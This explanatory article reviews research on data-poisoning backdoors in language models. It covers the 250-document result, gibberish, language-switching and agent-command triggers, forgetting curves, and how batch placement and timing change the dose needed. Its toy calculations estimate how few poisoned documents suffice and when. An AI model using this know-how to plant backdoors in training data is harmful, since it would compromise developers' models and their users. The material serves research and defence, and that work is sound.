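# How training dynamics change the number of poisoned documents a backdoor needs

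## Backdoors, poisoned documents and how the required number is measured

In a data poisoning attack, someone adds texts to a machine-learning model's training data to teach it a behaviour its developers do not want. One such behaviour is a backdoor, which appears only when the input contains a certain word, phrase or pattern, called the trigger. Large language models are open to this attack because their developers train them on huge quantities of public web text, and anyone can put text on the web. Ordinary testing rarely finds a backdoor because a tester who does not know the trigger has no reason to type it.

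The risk of a backdoor attack depends partly on how many poisoned documents the attacker needs. Researchers used to express this number as a percentage of the training data. The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* describes a joint study by the institute, which is a British government body, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. In that study, however, as few as 250 documents implanted a backdoor in every model the researchers tried, and the number did not grow with the size of the model or its training data.

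The required dose is the smallest number of distinct poisoned documents that brings a backdoor to a stated success level in a given training run. A figure such as 250 documents is incomplete without the success level and the run, because the dose depends on both.

### How a language model trains

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. The models discussed here have between 600 million and 13 billion of them. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, developers run the model over raw text and adjust the weights to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next.

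The adjustment happens a batch at a time. A batch is a set of text sequences that the computer processes together. From it the training program calculates a gradient, which gives for each weight the direction in which the prediction error grows, averaged over the batch. It then moves every weight a little the other way:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

Each such change is called an update, and the learning rate sets how far it moves the weights. In practice, optimisers rescale the gradient first, but the learning rate still multiplies the step. An epoch is one full pass over a dataset.

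For example, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters for one epoch on about 96 billion tokens. Each batch held 192 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 786,000 tokens, so the whole run took roughly 122,000 updates. The learning rate peaked at 0.001 and fell smoothly to a hundredth of that by the end.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant or an agent. Hu and colleagues used three common stages: supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers; preference training, which uses pairs of answers with one marked as better; and reinforcement learning, which has the model attempt tasks and rewards successful attempts. These stages are short, use small learning rates, and go over the same data several times.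 Hu and colleagues fine-tuned for five epochs at a learning rate of 0.00004 and used a rate of 0.000001 for preference training.

### Four ways of counting poison

An attacker's contribution can be counted in at least four ways, and much of the literature uses only one of them at a time.

The number of distinct documents is the number of different poisoned texts in the training data. An exposure is each time the model trains on a poisoned document, so one poisoned document in a fine-tuning set used for five epochs gives five exposures. A poisoned update is an update whose batch contains at least one poisoned document. The poisoning rate is the share of all training data that is poisoned, usually measured in tokens.

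The table works out the four numbers for some invented cases, with documents of 1,680 tokens each.

| Case | Distinct documents | Exposures | Poisoned updates | Poisoning rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 documents scattered through 12 billion tokens, one pass | 250 | 250 | about 250 | 0.0035% |
| The same, in a run of 260 billion tokens | 250 | 250 | about 250 | 0.00016% |
| 250 documents packed 25 to a batch, 12 billion tokens, one pass | 250 | 250 | 10 | 0.0035% |
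| 250 documents, each used four times and scattered, 12 billion tokens in all | 250 | 1,000 | about 1,000 | 0.014% |

Researchers usually measured poisoning as a percentage of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to test whether poisoned pretraining data could compromise a chatbot after post-training, and it assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of all tokens. For the simplest backdoor, the study also tested lower rates, in tenfold steps down to 0.0001%, and found that the backdoor still worked at 0.001%. But all the models, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so a rate of 0.001% always meant a million poisoned tokens. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the backdoor needs a fixed percentage of the training data or a fixed number of poisoned tokens.

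A fixed percentage and a fixed number of poisoned documents imply different risks as the training data grows. If an attacker needed to poison 0.1% of the tokens, a run of 12 billion tokens would take about 7,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each, and a run of 260 billion would take about 155,000. Large models would then be much safer than small ones. If the attacker needs a fixed number of documents, a larger training set gives no protection, and a bigger web crawl offers more places to insert them.

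### The 72-model experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, set out to separate the two. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. This amount is called Chinchilla-optimal, after the study that proposed it as the best use of a given computing budget. The researchers inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at uniformly random positions in each dataset.

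Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half-size and double-size datasets, which brought the number of configurations to 24. They ran each configuration with three random seeds, which fix the chance elements of a run, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor was the simple one from Zhang and colleagues, a denial-of-service attack: after the trigger the model should produce gibberish, and without the trigger it should write normally. To detect gibberish the researchers used perplexity, a standard measure of how improbable a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens to which the model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N,

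perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N )

which is the inverse of the (geometric) average probability per token. If every token had probability one in twenty, the perplexity would be 20. Fluent text scores low because most of its words are fairly predictable, and random tokens score very high.

At intervals during training, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 held-out text excerpts, once with the trigger appended and once without, and compared the average perplexity of the continuations. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because a reader could then plainly see the damage to the text. They acknowledge that they chose this threshold by eye, but the results were not close to it. In the charts that Anthropic published with the study, perplexity without the trigger stays at 50 or less at every model size, while perplexity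 with the trigger reaches the hundreds in successfully poisoned models.

The attack succeeded at all four model sizes with 250 documents and at none with 100. In Anthropic's charts for 250 documents, the rise stays near zero through roughly the first half of training. The 2-billion-parameter model departs from zero first, at about 45% of the run. The 7- and 13-billion models follow at 55 to 60% and end with rises of 400 to 500. The 600-million model starts last, at about 75%, and reaches only about 240. With 500 documents, all four curves climb together between about 25% and 55% of the run and are hard to tell apart.

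The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them make 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's 260 billion. The smallest model ended up with the weakest backdoor of the four, even though its poisoning rate was over twenty times that of the largest.

Souly and colleagues' experiment shows that the number of poisoned documents this backdoor requires lies somewhere between 100 and 250. They tested no amounts in between, and 250 was the smaller of the two that worked. The curves for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models start to climb once the model has trained on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, whether the run contained 250 or 500. This doesn't establish that 125 in total would be enough, because a run with 500 documents delivers its first 125 within a quarter of the training,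 while a run with only 125 would spread them over all of it.

Anyone repeating the measurement could also mistake a single early reading above the threshold for a successful backdoor. The charts show that in the 600-million runs, perplexity after the trigger was already 200 to 350 when training began, before the model could have learned any backdoor. It then fell to between 50 and 100 and only later rose for good.

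### Success rates and precision

A rise in average perplexity does not show on what share of prompts the backdoor fires. Most other studies report that share as the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of triggered prompts on which the model shows the implanted behaviour. Zhang and colleagues reported an ASR even for gibberish. They counted a response as gibberish if a separate model gave it a perplexity above 100, which means that its average token had a probability below 1%. Their threshold of 100 applies to the perplexity of a single response, while the threshold of 50 in the 72-model experiment applies to the difference between two averages, so the two are not interchangeable.

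ASR alone is not enough, because a model that produced gibberish on every prompt would score 100%. Researchers therefore also measure clean accuracy, the share of prompts without a trigger on which the model behaves normally, and near-trigger accuracy (NTA), the share of prompts with a similar but wrong trigger on which it behaves normally. A low NTA means that the model responds to more than the exact trigger, perhaps to any unusual phrase in that position. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned to make it comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The model's ASR was 96%, its clean accuracy was 100% and its NTA was 93%.

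ASR depends on how successes are counted. Hu and colleagues, whose models were command-line agents, drew 32 responses to each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if at least one response showed the implanted behaviour. They reasoned that a deployed agent meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. Their strongest 4-billion-parameter configuration had an ASR of 92.7% by this method, but 50.9% when each response was counted separately. For a weaker configuration, the two figures were 10.5% and 1.8%. Required doses from two studies are comparable only if both studies counted successes in the same way.

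The number of poisoned documents a backdoor needs also depends on chance. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in fine-tuned agents, describes 161 training runs on a 4-billion-parameter model and counts a backdoor as installed when ASR reaches 90%. When the number of poisoned examples was close to the number needed, the random seed determined whether the backdoor was installed, and the training loss did not predict the outcome. Hu and colleagues saw similar variation. In one configuration of their 1.7-billion-parameter model, three runs that differed only in the seed ended with success rates from 24.4% to 83.5%. The required number is better thought of as a range over which success becomes likely than as a sharp threshold, and three seeds per configuration, as in the 72-model experiment, give only a rough idea of how wide that range is.

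### Why the backdoors produce gibberish or German

The largest experiment on pretraining poisoning used a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish. Attackers would gain little from this behaviour, but researchers can test for it in a model that has had no post-training, so they can follow the backdoor as it forms.

Compliance with harmful requests, the behaviour researchers would most like to study, fails this test because a freshly pretrained model has not learned to refuse anything. It tends to continue a harmful text with or without the trigger, so a compliance backdoor makes no visible difference until safety training has taught the model to refuse. Backdoors that produce vulnerable code raise a similar problem, since Anthropic notes that they can only be reliably measured after fine-tuning for the task. Three of the four attacks by Zhang and colleagues aimed at more useful behaviours,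 but they offered only sample outputs for their pretrained models and took their measurements after post-training. Measuring this way requires a full pretraining run plus post-training for each data point, and it doesn't show how the backdoor developed during training.

Gibberish is abnormal at every stage of training, and so is an abrupt change of language. For their smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues therefore used a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German after the trigger. They continued the training of Pythia, an open model whose developers had published its intermediate states, and measured ASR, clean accuracy and NTA during this training. Language switching requires the model to keep producing sensible text, whereas a gibberish backdoor makes it stop. Switching is also easy to score, and a model does not score higher just because it is more capable.

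Because of this convenience, the best-measured backdoors are the easy ones. Hu and colleagues tested a harder one after post-training, in which an agent runs a command of the attacker's choosing. In five runs with 250 poisoned documents, across three model sizes and two kinds of trigger, the success rate was zero even with 32 attempts per prompt. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the highest success rate was 1.4%. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 50,000 poisoned documents reached 20.8%.

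These runs do not contradict the 72-model experiment, but they show how little we can generalise from it. They differ from it in several ways at once, because the behaviour is harder, the test comes after post-training, each result comes from a single run, and the documents are much shorter. Hu and colleagues' poisoning rates and document counts imply about 200 tokens per document, so 250 of their documents hold about 50,000 tokens of poison, about an eighth of the 420,000 in the gibberish experiment. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the behaviour itself. Souly and colleagues list whether harder behaviours need more data as a question for future work.

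### What 250 was measured under

Scattering the poisoned documents at random is realistic, because an attacker who posts text on the web cannot control the order in which a developer's training program reaches it. Zhang and colleagues and Hu and colleagues made the same assumption. Random placement also affects the counting. If 250 poisoned documents, each kept in one piece, are scattered across the 122,000 updates of the run by Hu and colleagues, there is about a three in four chance that no two share a batch. If the run also makes a single pass over the data, the numbers of distinct documents, exposures and poisoned updates are all 250 or very close to it.

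Results from the 72 models show that the poisoning rate is the wrong thing to count, at least for this backdoor and up to 13 billion parameters. They cannot show which of the other three numbers is right, because the three never differ in that design. They do differ in real training, where developers often draw more heavily on sources they trust, such as Wikipedia. Hu and colleagues point out that many developers now also add a late phase of pretraining with extra weight on high-quality data. The model trains on a document from such a source several times, possibly late in the run, when the learning rate is low. The figure of 250 was measured with random placement, a single pass and one simple type of behaviour, and a different choice for any of these can change it.

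## How one exposure is learned and then fades

The 72-model experiment cannot show what a single poisoned document does to a model or how long the effect lasts. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) studied this more closely with harmless invented facts in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They trained models on short texts containing these facts and checked after every update how well the models knew them. Each exposure made a fact a little more probable, and later training on other text gradually reduced that gain. A model ends up knowing a fact only if the gains arrive faster than they fade.

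### Invented facts in a resumed training run

Chang and colleagues used OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute publishes checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during pretraining, along with the optimiser state and the exact order of the training data. The researchers could therefore resume a run almost as if it had never stopped, with a few texts swapped in. They resumed the 7-billion-parameter model after 177 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and a 1-billion-parameter model at similar points. Each batch held 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens.

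OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the facts as 120 encyclopedia-style passages about fictional entities, such as a government of Mars. The models trained on 40 of the passages ten times word for word, with 100 updates between exposures. They trained on another 40 on the same schedule but in a new paraphrase each time, and on the last 40 only once. The injections ended after 1,000 updates, and ordinary pretraining continued for another 1,500.

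Each passage came with 15 probes, sentences whose last few words the model had to supply. Five repeated a sentence from the passage, five reworded those sentences, and five could be completed only by combining several facts from the passage. The researchers recorded the log probability the model gave the correct ending. Adding 1 to a natural log probability multiplies the probability by about 2.7, so an ending that starts at one in a million needs many such gains before the model is likely to write it.

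### Effectivity and retainability

Chang and colleagues defined one measure for the gain and another for the loss. Both start from the peak that the log probability reaches shortly after an exposure:

effectivity = (log probability at the peak after an exposure) − (log probability just before that exposure)

retainability after t updates = (log probability t updates after the last peak − log probability before the first exposure) / (log probability at the last peak − log probability before the first exposure)

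Suppose a probe's value is −8 before the model has seen the passage, −5 at the peak after the tenth exposure, and −7 some time later. Its retainability is then (−7 + 8) / (−5 + 8), or one third. In the repeated conditions, retainability measures how much of the total gain from ten exposures remains, not how much remains from a single exposure.

Momentum delays the peak until some updates after the exposure. OLMo's optimiser keeps a running average of recent gradients and moves the weights along that average. At each update, the average keeps 90% of its old value and takes 10% from the new gradient. A batch delivers a tenth of its push at once, nine tenths of that amount at the next update, and so on. After k updates it has delivered 1 − 0.9ᵏ of its push, which is 65% after 10 updates, 90% after 22 and 99.5% after 50. Chang and colleagues therefore looked for the peak within 50 updates of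 each exposure.

### How much one exposure teaches

The model learned no more from one exposure to a new passage after 1.5 trillion tokens of training than after 177 billion. The learning rate had fallen between checkpoints, which might have hidden an improvement, so Chang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same constant learning rate at all three checkpoints and again found none. The 7-billion-parameter model did gain more per exposure than the 1-billion model when both started from the same learning rate.

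The gain was largest on a model's first exposure to a passage and roughly constant for each exposure after that. Apart from the fading, the total gain for these facts was therefore close to proportional to the number of exposures.

By contrast, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, found that checkpoints from late in pretraining learned less new material than early ones. They took OLMo checkpoints of the same two sizes and trained each further on 205,000 biomedical texts, with the invented passages mixed in ten times. They link the difference to models drawing on fewer of their stored internal patterns as pretraining goes on.

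Kim and colleagues tested the models at the end of the additional training, so their figure combines what the models learned from the exposures with what they forgot during later updates, whereas effectivity measures only the gain. The late checkpoints may have retained less rather than learned less. Neither study found that a model learned more from an exposure because it had already trained for longer.

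### How the gain fades

Forgetting was fast at first and then slow. When Chang and colleagues plotted retainability against the logarithm of the number of updates since the last peak, the points fell close to a straight line, which explained over 80% of the variance for repeated and reworded sentences and over 65% for the probes that combined facts. They call this a power law, but the equation they fitted is a different one:

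change in retainability between t₁ and t₂ ≈ −a × log(t₂ / t₁)

This equation describes logarithmic decay, in which retention drops by the same amount with every tenfold increase in time and reaches zero at a definite point, whereas under a power law it would shrink by the same factor each time and never reach zero. The logarithm must be to base 10, because with natural logarithms the researchers' estimates of that point would fall inside a single batch. A constant a of 0.25 therefore means that a quarter of the peak gain disappears between the 10th and the 100th update, and another quarter between the 100th and the 1,000th.

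For the 7-billion-parameter model, a ranged from 0.14 to 0.26 depending on the checkpoint, the kind of probe and whether the passages were repeated or paraphrased. The table gives the values for sentences copied from passages repeated word for word, with the points of total loss converted from tokens to updates.

| Tokens seen before resuming | Learning rate on resuming | Decay constant a | Estimated point of total loss | Decay constant a at one constant learning rate (batch of 128) |
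| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 177 billion | 0.000280 | 0.26 | about 24,000 updates | 0.29 |
| 500 billion | 0.000237 | 0.25 | about 25,000 updates | 0.30 |
| 1.5 trillion | 0.000101 | 0.20 | about 93,000 updates | 0.35 |

The last checkpoint appears to forget more slowly, but Chang and colleagues attribute this to its lower learning rate, since the difference disappeared when all three checkpoints trained at the same rate. They tracked the facts for only about 1,500 updates after the last exposure, so their estimates of when the facts would be completely forgotten are extrapolations that reach 16 to 60 times further than the data.

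Chang and colleagues infer from these estimates that there is a maximum gap between exposures, beyond which the model loses each gain before the next exposure and never learns the fact, however long it trains. Poisoned documents in known experiments are much closer together than that. For example, 250 documents scattered through a run of 122,000 updates, like the one by Hu and colleagues, would be about 490 updates apart on average.

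When the batch was cut from 2,048 sequences to 128, the model learned more from each exposure, as one would expect when one sequence makes up a larger share of the averaged gradient, but the gain usually faded faster. At the 500-billion-token checkpoint, a rose from 0.25 to 0.31 for the repeated sentences, and the estimated point of total loss fell from about 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion. Most of that 37-fold difference arises because the smaller batches hold a sixteenth as many tokens. The point of total loss fell from about 25,000 to 11,000 when counted in updates.

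### A toy model of the required dose

A simple calculation shows how much fading alone could change the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs. It is only an illustration, and its numbers do not come from any backdoor. Assume that each exposure adds 1 unit of learning, that a backdoor works if the model holds 20 units when training ends, and that the run lasts 10,000 updates. After t updates, an exposure retains

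retention = 1 − 0.1 × ln(1 + t)

and nothing once this falls below zero, which happens after about 22,000 updates. The slope of 0.1 per natural logarithm is 0.23 per tenfold increase in time, which is within the range that Chang and colleagues measured.

If the model sees all the poison at the start, each document retains 1 − 0.1 × ln(10,001), or 0.079 units, and the attacker needs 20 / 0.079, about 253 documents. If all of it comes at the very end, nothing has faded and 20 documents are enough. For documents spread evenly over a run of T updates, the average retention is

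1 − 0.1 × [ (1 + T) × ln(1 + T) / T − 1 ]

which is 0.179 for 10,000 updates, so the attacker needs about 112. The same backdoor, in the same run, takes anywhere from 20 to 253 documents depending only on when the model sees them.

### Later tests of the forgetting curve

The closest test of this curve on single exposures is *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026). The researchers repeated the official mid-training of OLMo 2 1B, a late phase of 50 billion tokens and 23,852 updates, but swapped in thousands of real documents, choosing one at random from each pair of similar documents. The released model had trained on the same data in the same order without the insertions, so they could compare the two models at 24 matching checkpoints.

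On average, one exposure raised a document's log probability at the end of the phase by 0.022 per token, which makes each token about 2% more probable. The gain spiked after an exposure and then decayed, with 68% of the peak remaining after 1,000 to 2,000 updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000 and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. These percentages are upper bounds, because the first checkpoint after an exposure came 495 updates later on average and missed the true peak. For a fair comparison, the toy model's retention can be divided by its value after 495 updates, which gives 71%, 39% and 12% at the midpoints of the three intervals. The agreement with the real run at the first two is partly luck, since the real run's learning rate was falling towards zero, which slows forgetting. But a straight line against the logarithm of time fits the three measurements better than a power law or a constant percentage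 loss per update.

Other work found a similar general pattern. In *FOREVER* (2026), a 600-million-parameter model learned a series of tasks in sequence, and its loss on the earlier tasks rose about seven times faster in the first stage than later. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) retrained a version of OLMo 2 1B from scratch and found that the likelihood of individual batches jumped right after the model trained on them, then lost much of that gain. Evidence for the toy model's prediction about position is mixed. In *Hubble* (2025), texts inserted only early were less well memorised than texts inserted only late, but in the run by Banaei and colleagues the two were about equal.

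The curve's tail matters most for backdoors, and here the evidence conflicts with the toy model. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) trained a model on one special batch and then returned it to its normal data. The share of the batch that the model had memorised never fell below a certain baseline, which was higher for larger models. Some of that baseline may be text the model could have predicted without seeing the batch, but if even a small part of an exposure's effect is permanent, the required dose behaves quite differently in long runs. The table extends the toy model to other run lengths and adds a version in which retention never falls below 0.1.

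| Length of run (updates) | All at the start | Spread evenly | All at the end | Spread evenly, retention never below 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 65 | 49 | 20 | 49 |
| 10,000 | 253 | 112 | 20 | 111 |
| 20,000 | about 2,070 | 182 | 20 | 142 |
| 100,000 | impossible | 908 | 20 | 185 |

Without the floor, the number of evenly spread documents needed keeps growing, and beyond about 22,000 updates it grows in proportion to the length of the run. An attacker would then need a fixed percentage of the training data, the old assumption that the 72-model experiment overturned. With the floor, the number levels off and never exceeds 200. A lasting trace would therefore help explain why the dose stayed between 100 and 250 documents while the training data grew more than twentyfold. Larger models also gain more from each exposure, which could explain the same result by offsetting the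 extra fading in their longer runs. But those larger gains cannot explain why Souly and colleagues also found little change when they halved or doubled the data for a model of the same size.

### What the toy model leaves out

The toy model assumes that every exposure produces the same gain. In real training the learning rate changes during the run, which affects both the size of each gain and how fast it fades. The figure of 20 documents at the very end is also too low. Because of momentum, a document in the last batch would have only about a tenth of its effect on the weights before training stopped, and 20 documents in one batch would have to share a single update.

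The assumption that gains add together is better supported. Chang and colleagues saw roughly constant gains over ten exposures, and Banaei and colleagues found that the effect on a document's likelihood grew nearly in proportion to the number of copies, up to 32. Nobody has shown the same for poisoned documents, which have to teach a link between a trigger and a behaviour rather than a piece of text. Different poisoned documents might reinforce that link more or less than copies of one fact reinforce each other.

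The toy model also assumes that quantity is the only property of the later training data that affects forgetting. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), a model learned one fact and then ten others. It could still answer questions about the first fact 8 to 9% of the time when the later facts came as repeated statements, and 44 to 48% of the time when they came as varied examples. The form in which it had learned the first fact made almost no difference.

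A more basic limitation is that Chang and colleagues measured the log probability of facts, whereas an attack success rate depends on what the model writes. They acknowledge that they did not test this. A log probability can rise for a long time before the model's output changes, because the right answer must first become more likely than every alternative. This might be why perplexity in Anthropic's charts stayed flat for the first half of the runs with 250 documents and then climbed. Bordt and Pawelczyk measured both probability and accuracy. They kept adding paraphrases of four of the invented passages throughout a run until the model gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.05. It then answered 25% of the questions correctly.

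Likelihood and behaviour can also diverge as a model forgets. In the experiment with ten later facts, the first fact sometimes remained more likely than before training even though the model could no longer answer questions about it. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes a similar gap in models that learned two languages and were then trained on only one. They soon stopped producing the other language, but their internal representations of it changed much more slowly. A backdoor that has stopped firing may therefore still leave a trace in the weights that measurements of ASR alone would miss.

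Souly and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that the forgetting curve applies to backdoors. They trained a Pythia checkpoint from near the end of pretraining on five batches of only poisoned documents, then continued with clean data. The backdoor's ASR fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean updates, the same shape that Chang and colleagues found for facts. However, five fully poisoned batches are a very different dose from 250 scattered documents, and the similar shape does not mean that backdoors and facts fade at the same speed.

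## Poisoned documents packed into few batches or spread across many

A poisoned document has less effect on a model when its batch contains many other poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues found this when they put a hundred or more poisoned sequences into single batches while training a Pythia model. Random placement almost never puts that many in one batch during pretraining, so the effect matters mainly for small datasets and for researchers who use artificially dense batches to measure how many poisoned documents a backdoor needs.

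### The density and frequency experiment

Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from update 71,000 of 143,000, using the optimiser's saved state, and ran it for 100 updates with poison in some of the batches. The backdoor made the model switch from English to German. They varied how often a poisoned batch came (every update, every second update or every fifth) and its density, the share of its sequences that carried poison. The densities were 10%, 25% and 50%, or about 102, 256 and 512 of the 1,024 sequences in a batch.

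At any one density, the model needed about the same number of poisoned sequences to reach a given ASR whether the poisoned batches came back to back or with four clean batches between them. Batches with a higher density of poison required more poisoned sequences in total, but slightly fewer updates.

At a fixed density, the number of poisoned sequences and the number of poisoned updates grow together, so the frequency result is consistent with either one being what matters. Separating their effects requires varying the density. For example, a density of 10% at every update and a density of 50% at every fifth update both deliver about 10,200 poisoned sequences in 100 updates, but the first spreads them over 100 poisoned updates and the second over 20. If only the number of sequences mattered, the two mixtures would work equally well. Souly and colleagues found the sparser batches more efficient,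 although they describe the overall effect of density and frequency as minimal.

The frequency result covers only gaps of up to five updates between poisoned batches, whereas 250 documents scattered through a long pretraining run would be hundreds of updates apart. A backdoor fades very little in five updates, and an optimiser with momentum is still applying part of the gradient from one poisoned batch when the next arrives. The experiment therefore cannot show that realistic spacing does not weaken a backdoor. The backdoors also faded at different speeds under later clean training, depending on the mixture used.

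### The sequential-updates hypothesis

Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of sequential updates on poisoned data to learn a backdoor. Packing the same number of poisoned documents into fewer batches gives fewer such updates, which would explain why dense batches require more poisoned documents. They leave testing this to future work.

The strictest form of the hypothesis, that only the number of poisoned updates matters, is unlikely to be right. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues trained three Pythia checkpoints on batches made entirely of poisoned data, and all three had a high ASR after four batches. If density didn't matter, four documents scattered across four batches would also implant the backdoor. A looser version is more plausible, in which an update's effect grows less than proportionally with the amount of poison it contains.

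"Sequential" could also mean uninterrupted, and this reading makes a large difference. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, modelled an attacker who is one of many parties taking turns to compute a model's updates and who must complete a set number of poisoned ones. They worked out two extremes. If a clean update leaves the attacker's progress intact, the expected number of updates before the backdoor works is

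τ / p

where τ is the number of poisoned updates needed and p is the chance that any given update is poisoned. If a single clean update wipes out all progress, it is

(1 − p^τ) / ((1 − p) × p^τ)

With τ = 10 and p = 0.2, the attacker waits about 50 updates in the first case and about 12 million in the second. The Pythia results rule out a complete reset, because the model learned the backdoor even when only every fifth update was poisoned and no two poisoned updates were adjacent. Seddik and colleagues tested their model only on a small image classifier that needed two poisoned updates, so their experiment provides little evidence about how many a language model needs.

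### Why ten examples in one batch teach less than ten updates

Grouping poisoned documents into few batches or spreading them across many would make no difference if each weight update were tiny and the gradient hardly changed as the weights moved. A batch's gradient is an average, so ten poisoned sequences in one batch push the weights ten times as hard as one. Under those conditions, one batch with ten poisoned sequences would have the same effect as ten batches with one each. This equivalence fails in practice for at least two reasons.

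One reason spreading poisoned documents across batches can strengthen a backdoor is that successive updates build on each other. The training program computes the gradient for every sequence in a batch at the same weights, so no sequence's gradient reflects the changes caused by the others. Suppose a backdoor's strength is the product of two weights in successive layers, both starting at 0.1. The gradient of a product pushes each weight in proportion to the size of the other. With a step size of 0.1 per example, ten poisoned examples in one batch raise both weights once, from 0.1 to 0.2, and the product is 0.04. Ten successive updates with one example each raise both weights by 10% ten times, to 0.26, and the product is 0.067. The increase from the starting product of 0.01 is nearly twice as large with successive updates.

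The other reason is the optimiser. Adam, the type of optimiser that most language-model developers use, divides each weight's average gradient by a running measure of how large that gradient has recently been. A gradient ten times as large therefore does not move the weight ten times as far once poison makes up much of it. A simplified formula for the push that one update gives a weight is

push = learning rate × k × g / √(s² + (k × g)²)

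where k is the number of poisoned sequences in the batch, g is what one of them adds to the gradient, and s is the typical size of the gradient from clean text. The table assumes that g is 1% of s and that the backdoor needs a total push of five times the learning rate. Both numbers are invented.

| Poisoned sequences per batch | Push per update (in learning rates) | Poisoned updates needed | Poisoned sequences needed |
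| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.010 | 500 | 500 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 50 | about 500 |
| 102 | 0.71 | 7 | about 710 |
| 256 | 0.93 | 5.4 | about 1,370 |
| 512 | 0.98 | 5.1 | about 2,610 |

With up to about ten poisoned sequences per batch, crowding adds almost nothing to the number of documents the attacker needs, and success depends on the total number of documents. Beyond a hundred per batch, each update already has close to its maximum effect, so the number of updates matters more. When the number per batch rises from 102 to 512, the toy model needs slightly fewer updates but several times as many sequences in total, which matches the direction of the Pythia results. The toy model exaggerates the effect for an isolated crowded batch, because the optimiser's running measure covers many recent updates and takes time to rise.

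### How often random documents share a batch

Whether any of this matters for a real attack depends on how many poisoned documents land in the same batch. If n documents fall at random into T batches, each pair has a 1 in T chance of sharing one, so the expected number of pairs that do is

n × (n − 1) / (2 × T)

Pythia's original batch held 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, according to *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024). At that size, the 260 billion tokens of the largest run in the 72-model experiment make about 124,000 batches. If 250 poisoned documents are placed at random, they form 31,125 pairs, and the expected number of pairs that share a batch is 31,125 / 124,000, or about 0.25.

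Smaller runs have fewer batches, so poisoned documents share a batch more often, but the overlap stays small. The smallest model's 12 billion tokens make about 5,700 such batches. Among 250 poisoned documents, about five pairs would share a batch, leaving about 245 poisoned updates instead of 250. The 50,000 short documents that Hu and colleagues needed for their agent backdoor would fall in about 41,000 of their run's 122,000 updates, so even there a typical poisoned batch would hold one or two.

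If poisoned sequences were placed at random, an attacker would have to control 10% of all training sequences to match the lowest density in the Pythia experiment, or about 12.7 million sequences in the 124,000-batch run. Even at the 0.1% rate that researchers assumed before the 72-model experiment, each batch would contain only about one poisoned sequence. Souly and colleagues also don't expect the density effect in realistic attacks. It could still appear if a developer didn't shuffle the data and the poisoned documents were next to each other in the source.

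### Small datasets and fine-tuning

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough that several poisoned examples can land in the same batch. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, for one epoch in batches of 32. A dataset of 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, fills only 32 batches, and nearly all of them contain poisoned examples, about three each. In a dataset of 100,000 examples, the same 100 are spread over about 98 batches. The second case has about three times as many poisoned updates, yet they found that dataset size had little effect on attack success rate (ASR).

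This is weak evidence that mild crowding is harmless, because the larger dataset also involves far more clean training. That gives a backdoor more opportunity to fade, and the two effects may partly cancel out. Souly and colleagues removed crowding when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, a commercial OpenAI model, by fixing the batch size at one, so that every poisoned example had its own update. They needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to push ASR above 80% in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. The near-constant number therefore does not depend on how poisoned examples are grouped into batches.

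*SilentCall* also found little sign that packing poisoned examples more densely makes a backdoor harder to install. Its fine-tuning runs combined 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples with 795 to 3,181 clean ones. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when those examples made up almost half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Success showed no steady trend when the runs were grouped by poisoned share. If half the data were poisoned, a batch of 32 would contain about 16 poisoned examples, far fewer than the hundreds in the Pythia batches.

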